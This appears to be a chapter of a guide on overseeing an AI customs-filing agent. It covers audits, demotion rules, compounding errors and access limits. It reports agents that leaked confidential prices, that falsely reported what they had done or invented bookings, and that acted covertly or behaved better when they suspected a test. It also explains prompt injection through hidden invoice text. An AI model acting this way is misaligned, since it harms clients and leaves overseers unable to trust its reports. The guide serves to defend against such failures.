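According to *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), people commonly switch to a newer model by changing its name in the settings, assuming it will do everything at least as well. The paper tested this assumption on models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments into wrong ones. Switching back did the same to 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments.

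Together, these figures imply that Llama 3.1 made about 19% more correct judgments overall, even though it got wrong about one in fifteen of those Llama 3 had got right. Such losses were much higher with another prompt for nearly all the model families, so a prompt that suits the old model may not suit its replacement.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such a loss a negative flip:

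**negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong after / cases right before**

The paper examined whether signals available when a model answers can predict which answers will flip. As its title indicates, none did so universally, so a broker can't rely on one to pick out the shirts at risk and should rerun them all.

These experiments tested single answers, but Milletarì and Kundu's banking agent showed the same pattern after further training. Even a small loss matters when a class has a 1% error limit. If the old agent got 99.5% of T-shirts right, a negative flip rate slightly above 1% would put the new agent over the limit, even if it corrected every old mistake.

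Retesting takes less work than the original test because the answers are already on file. With 50 classes of 299 cases each, the software prepares 14,950 entries, perhaps overnight, and clerks check only the entries that differ from the stored answers. As in the original test, the cases count as evidence only if nobody used them to adjust the new version. A period in shadow mode is still useful because the stored files don't include the latest invoices.

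The broker also has to recheck everything it tuned to the old model. With the new model, a confidence of 96% may correspond to a different error rate, and the agent may ask for help more or less often.

The old version can keep filing during the retest, provided the vendor still offers it. The broker should therefore specify an exact version in its contract, so that the vendor can't replace the model without notice. If the new version later performs poorly, the broker can return to the old one, but only for classes that the old one was tested on. For example, if the broker added socks after the upgrade, they go back to clerks.

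### How long does a fault go unnoticed?

Some changes are not on any list, and the broker learns about them only from the audit sample. Suppose the agent completes 5,000 cases a day, and clerks check 100 of them at random. Normally, 0.5% of the agent's cases are wrong. One morning the error rate jumps to 3%, or 150 wrong cases a day.

The broker's alarm sounds when a day's sample contains three or more errors. It sounds falsely on 1.4% of normal days, or about one in 71. After the jump, it has a 58% chance of catching the fault each day. Detection takes an average of 1/0.58, or about 1.7 days, by which time about 260 cases are wrong. This assumes clerks finish each day's audit the same day. If they are two days behind, another 300 cases go wrong.

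| Cases audited per day | Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms, share of normal days | Chance of catching the fault each day | Wrong cases by then, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 9.0% | 81% | about 190 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.4% | 58% | about 260 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.9% | 85% | about 180 |
| 500 | 7 | 1.4% | 99% | about 150 |

Auditing five times as many cases prevents about 110 errors per fault, which saves around $55,000 at $500 an error. But if such a fault occurs once in 100 days, the larger sample requires 40,000 extra reviews between faults, which cost $400,000 at $10 each. Enlarging the sample for a few days after a known change, such as a new tariff or model version, makes more sense than keeping it large all year.

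Smaller faults can do more damage because they take longer to find. If the error rate rises only to 1%, the three-error alarm has an 8% chance of sounding each day, so it takes almost 13 days to sound on average. By then, the agent has handled about 630 cases incorrectly.

The broker can do better with the same 100 audits by recording which class each error belongs to. Suppose the 5,000 cases come from 40 equally large classes, and the overall error rate jumped to 3% because the agent now gets every case in one class wrong. An alarm that sounds at two errors in the same class has a 72% chance of catching this each day, and it sounds falsely on only 0.3% of normal days. It also identifies the class the broker should check. None of this works if the auditors don't know about a new tariff, because they will approve entries with the old duty.

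### Demoting at once and promoting slowly

Under Weber and Taneja's scheme, the software automatically demotes a skill when people correct too much of its work or when its cases look too unfamiliar. To regain the permission, the agent has to pass the whole promotion test again and get a person's authorization.

The costs support this asymmetry. In the example, the agent gets all 125 of the failed class's daily cases wrong, which costs $62,500 a day. Clerks could handle those cases for $1,875, including the cost of errors at a 1% rate. If the alarm is false and the class is healthy, giving it to clerks costs about $1,560 a day more than leaving it with the agent. Demotion is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 2.5% chance that the class has really failed.

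But slow promotion makes each false alarm last longer. At 125 cases a day, the broker needs about three days to collect 299 test cases. If the three-error alarm demoted the whole agent, 15,000 cases would go to people in those three days. An office with room for 100 extra reviews a day would need almost 150 days to clear them, but the next false alarm would come after about 71 days on average, so the backlog would never clear even if the agent never had a real fault. Demoting only the suspect class would send 375 cases to clerks in three days, and the same office could clear them by the fourth day.

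Weber and Taneja use a correction rate as the trigger so that ordinary mistakes don't move an agent back and forth between levels, but a rate over a small sample doesn't prevent this. If clerks audit 20 sock entries a week, one error makes the error rate 5%, and an agent that gets 0.5% of entries wrong has almost a 10% chance of at least one error in each week's audit. The broker should require at least two errors, or count over a longer period.

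A quick check can also shorten false alarms. On the evening of the alarm, clerks could examine 20 more entries from the suspect class. If the agent still gets only 0.5% wrong, there is a 90% chance that all 20 are right. If they are, the broker might restore the permission without a full retest, provided nothing on its list of changes has happened. Weber and Taneja's rule doesn't allow this shortcut, which could restore the permission wrongly because an agent with a 3% error rate would also get all 20 right about half the time. A larger audit sample for the following week would reduce that risk.

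When a tariff change affects every import, as in February 2026, the broker can withdraw only the agent's permission to file and let it keep preparing entries until a specialist has determined the new duty. Demoting the agent class by class doesn't keep the queue short in this case.

Demotion stops new mistakes but doesn't correct entries the agent has already filed. If the alarm identifies one class, clerks can recheck everything the agent filed in it since the fault began. In the example with 40 classes, that is about 175 entries on average. If the alarm counts only total errors, clerks have to search thousands.

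## Do familiar inputs guarantee familiar behaviour?

A trust perimeter controls which shipments reach the agent, but any harm comes from what the agent does with them. Probably the most serious objection to the approach is that the agent can start from an ordinary T-shirt invoice and end up doing something nobody tested. This can happen because one mistake leads to others, a correct entry hides bad conduct, somebody designed the invoice to mislead, or the agent behaves differently in tests.

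### One slip can lead to untested situations

An agent that takes many steps creates most of its own later inputs. Suppose an invoice lists 200 dozen T-shirts and the agent records 200 shirts. Each shirt now appears to weigh and cost twelve times as much as usual, so the agent may decide that the goods are heavy sweaters and start looking up sweater codes. It is then working on a case that wasn't in any test, even though the original shipment was familiar.

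Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage such slips can do. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. The usual test measures how often the program departs from the expert's choice in situations that the expert reached. After its first mistake, though, the program may reach situations that the expert never did. If a wrong step costs at most 1, the task has T steps and the measured error rate is ε, their bound is

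**extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε**

With an error rate of 0.5% per step, the expected number of wrong steps in a 20-step task is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 if each slip affects only its own step. If a slip can lead to errors in later steps, the upper bound is 20² × 0.005 = 2, twenty times as high.

Slips do the most damage when they come early. An average slip rate of 0.5% per step over 20 steps could mean a 10% chance of a slip at the first step and no chance later. If that slip makes all 20 steps wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If the chance of a slip is the same at every step and each slip ruins the rest of the task, the expected number is about 1.

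Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks really are as bad as the bound allows. They also give a much better bound for a program whose error rate comes from situations that it reached itself:

**extra cost ≤ u × T × ε**

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action affects only the step where it happens, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1. If getting back on track takes three steps, u is 3 and the bound is 0.3.

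When a broker tests whole entries, with the agent working from its own earlier steps, the results already include errors caused by earlier errors. If the agent gets 299 entries right, the evidence for the 1% limit is equally good however its mistakes arise. But a test with no failures can't show whether a failure would mean one wrong field or a long series of wrong actions.

Experiments with language models mostly fall between the two extremes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. When the researchers put more wrong answers into a model's history, it made more mistakes later, and making the model larger didn't help. However, the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

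*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) asked 19 models to edit documents and then reverse each edit. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would restore the original. After 20 edits and reversals, the three best models had damaged about 25% of the content on average. A few severe failures caused about 80% of the damage across all the models.

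Short tests were a poor guide to how models would do over long runs. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after the first edit and reversal, but ended at 48% and 64%. But the damage slowed over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points in the first two steps and 19.1 over all 20; at a constant rate, it would have lost 32. Newer models may also do better, and 17 of the 19 models could already edit Python code without loss.

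### Checking again at every step

The natural response is to check for familiarity throughout the work as well as when a case arrives. In the T-shirt example, a program could compare the weight and price per shirt in the agent's draft with those in past entries. This check would stop the agent before it went looking for sweaters. The broker can also run a novelty detector that compares the agent's intermediate records with those from correct entries.

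More checks mean more false escalations. If the agent takes 20 steps and the check at each step flags 1% of familiar records, clerks could receive up to 20% of the familiar shipments. To keep the total at 1%, each check can flag only 0.05%. With the conformal test from the earlier section, a rate that low requires at least 1,999 stored records for every step. Most brokers would do better with three checks: after the agent reads the documents, after it chooses the code and before it files.

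Checks for unfamiliar inputs will miss a wrong value that looks ordinary. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small language model count records as they arrived. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when Serval changed one number in the model's history to a count that was ten too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When it was reminded of the correct count before each later message, it recovered within two steps every time.

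The model had only eight billion parameters and its reasoning mode was off, so this is weak evidence about current agents. Still, the remedy takes little work. An ordinary program can store the quantity, origin and value and supply them at each step, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its own notes. The program needs to get these values independently of the agent, or it will repeat the agent's misreading of "200 dozen". Asking the agent to review its own work is less reliable. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security risks, warns that repeated self-review may reinforce an early mistake.

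Serval also found that irrelevant text before each step made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. That is a reason to give the agent only the documents it needs for the shipment.

### A correct entry can hide bad conduct

Suppose the agent files a correct T-shirt entry but, while preparing it, opens another client's records and sends the importer's purchase prices to the supplier. The agent would still pass a test that compares only the finished entry with a clerk's.

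The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea looked for this kind of failure in ordinary office work, with nobody attacking the agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) covers three unnamed agents and 12 tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each agent, for a total of 720 runs.

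A run was fully correct if the agent met every requirement of the task, and fully safe if it handled all the data properly. Depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute, 15% to 58% of runs met both standards. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asked for the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, two agents always completed this task correctly but never fully safely. The third agent always protected the information, and 80% of its runs were both fully correct and fully safe.

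These rates are low partly because each task had between 5 and 15 requirements, and small chances of failing each one add up, as they do over the five parts of a customs entry. The agents usually met at least 80% of the individual requirements.

The agents' own accounts were unreliable too. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't tell a customer about internal risk flags, told the customer about them anyway, and then reported that it hadn't. Another claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared on the page, then added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed bookings.

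Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found the same problem in τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. They reexamined the successful runs of three models and found violations, such as breaking a company rule or inventing a detail, in 27% to 78% of them. When they counted a task as passed only if all four attempts succeeded without a violation, no model passed more than 24% of the tasks. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, so the comparison between models is less reliable than the general finding.

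Baek and colleagues also used a model as judge, but gave it narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). People checked a sample and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the requirements in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Vaguer questions may produce much less agreement. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which covers an earlier exercise with more countries, reports that two judge models' verdicts differed from people's about 23% and 28% of the time.

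To answer this part of the objection, the definition of success should include how the agent behaves. A T-shirt entry should pass only if the code, origin and value are right, every fact comes from a document, and the agent opened no unrelated records and sent nothing to anyone outside the office. The tester has to check this in a log of the agent's actions instead of asking the agent.

The broker also has to count the agent's opportunities to misbehave. An agent that fails before it reaches the confidential data will look safe, so Baek and colleagues excluded requirements the agent didn't get far enough to violate from their safety scores. Suppose only one shipment in ten has a file with confidential prices. A test of 299 entries with no errors then includes about 30 with such a file. By the rule of three, the agent could still mishandle prices in as many as 10% of entries with a price file,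 so the broker should test more of that kind.

The two institutes ran the same tasks with the same models but got different results. On the tasks Singapore designed, the best agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's. This is another reason for each broker to test its own installation.

### Somebody may design a shipment to look familiar

An invoice can contain text that a clerk can't see but a program will read. The hidden text might tell the agent to declare a lower value or skip the permit check. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it works if the agent treats text in a document as an order from its operator.

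The rule of three is of little use here, because it assumes that future cases resemble a random draw from the tested ones. Suppose one wording in a million fools the agent. A random test of 299 invoices has about a 0.03% chance of containing such a wording, and if ordinary suppliers occasionally used one by accident, the harm would be negligible. But an attacker who finds one can put it on every invoice. The error rate on that attacker's invoices then rises from one in a million to 100%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

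Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the agent, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The broker's target of 299 cases came from the same calculation.

A familiarity check may even help an attacker, who can imitate the cases that pass it. Someone who learns that the agent clears cotton T-shirts from established suppliers without human review will try to make a shipment's documents fit that description. Smugglers did this long before AI agents existed, and a convincing false invoice can fool a clerk too. But a clerk won't obey instructions hidden in invisible text, and different clerks may notice different things, while every copy of an agent is likely to fall for the same trick.

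Developers have made their agents harder to fool in this way, but researchers still get past particular defenses by adapting their attacks to them. So a broker can't treat the problem as solved, even if its agent blocked every known attack in testing. It should hire people to attack its own installation, and should report the results separately from the ordinary error rate. Even these tests can't rule out that a future attacker will invent a method that works.

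Random audits also help, since an attacker can't plan around them. If clerks check 10% of entries and can recognize the fraud, someone who sends 20 false entries has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. The clerks have to see everything in the original document that a program would read, including hidden text.

### Agents may recognize a test

All the evidence for a perimeter comes from tests, so that evidence would be misleading if the agent behaved better in tests than at work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly, for example by lying about their work or deliberately doing badly. After the training, o3's average rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

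The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks its actions are real.

The experiments deliberately gave the models reasons to deceive, whereas an agent handling a T-shirt entry usually has little to gain from choosing the wrong code on purpose. Baek and colleagues ran a test closer to office work and rarely found an agent stating that it was in a simulation. This happened in only one of the 12 tasks, booking a flight. After the website rejected a card, one agent decided that it was a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site and made up a reservation.

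Those agents became careless because they thought nothing was real, so they may behave better at work than they did in the tests. The result suggests that test recognition is a small problem in routine work, but the researchers could detect it only when an agent put it into words, so they may have missed some cases.

A broker can more easily keep an agent from recognising a test than a laboratory can, because shadow mode uses real shipments. UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools. The agent should have the same instructions as at work, with no mention of a test, and the same "file" button, with software intercepting the entry after the agent presses it.

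The broker can then compare the shadow results with the later audit sample. Suppose the agent made one mistake in 600 entries in shadow mode, and clerks find eight in 600 audited entries once it works alone. If the true error rate hadn't risen, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A new tariff or a change in the shipments could also explain the difference, but the broker should suspend the permission until somebody finds the cause.

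### Limits that don't depend on recognizing the case

None of these replies is complete. A check can miss an untested situation, a log can omit something important, and an attacker can find a new trick. The broker therefore needs a second safeguard that works even when the first wrongly classifies a shipment as familiar. Limits on actions, credentials and amounts can provide this because ordinary software enforces them, however the agent classifies the shipment.

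Suppose the detector mistakes the crop-spraying drone for a T-shirt shipment. With the login from the sample boundary, the customs system rejects any code outside 6109.10, so the agent can't file the drone under a sprayer or aircraft code. To file it at all, the agent would have to classify the drone as a T-shirt, which is a much less likely mistake.

The broker can limit what the agent can reach by giving it a login that opens only the current client's records and expires when the entry is finished. Even if hidden text leads the agent to look for other clients' prices, it can't open their files. If the agent also has no email account, it can't send the current client's prices to anyone.

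Limits on the number and value of entries cap the total damage. If a wrong T-shirt entry costs $500 and the agent may file 50 a day, its errors can't cost more than $25,000 a day. The broker also needs the cap on each entry's value suggested earlier, because one very expensive shipment could otherwise cause most of the loss. A value cap alone wouldn't be enough, since the agent could file thousands of small entries.

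| What goes wrong | What a limit stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes T-shirts for sweaters | The login rejects the sweater code | A T-shirt entry with the wrong quantity |
| The agent tries to share confidential prices | It has no email account | It copies the prices into a file note that other staff can read |
| Hidden text tells the agent to lower the declared value | A separate program rejects prices more than 10% below the past median | The agent declares up to 10% less than the usual price |
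| The agent takes less care at work than in tests | It can file only 50 entries a day | Up to 50 wrong entries a day until clerks notice |

The right-hand column shows why limits can't replace testing. Limits stop actions that are never acceptable, but not permitted actions taken in the wrong case. The baby T-shirts from the earlier example would still get through, because 6109.10 is a permitted code. Tight limits also block legitimate transactions, such as an invoice with a 15% supplier discount.

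Two different safeguards can still be much better than one. Suppose the familiarity check misses one in five unfamiliar shipments, and the limits stop nine in ten of the harmful actions that could follow. If the two fail independently, only 2% of those actions get through. They are more likely to fail independently than two detectors that read the same invoice, because a login's restrictions don't depend on the invoice. A price limit based on figures from that invoice would be less likely to fail independently, so the program should use past entries instead.

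The sample boundary also forbids the agent to change its own access or create other agents. The broker can test such restrictions without running the language model. A staff member logs in to a test copy of the system with the agent's credentials and tries to file an entry for a drone, open another client's records and raise the daily limit. If any attempt succeeds, the broker should correct the login before the agent files another entry.
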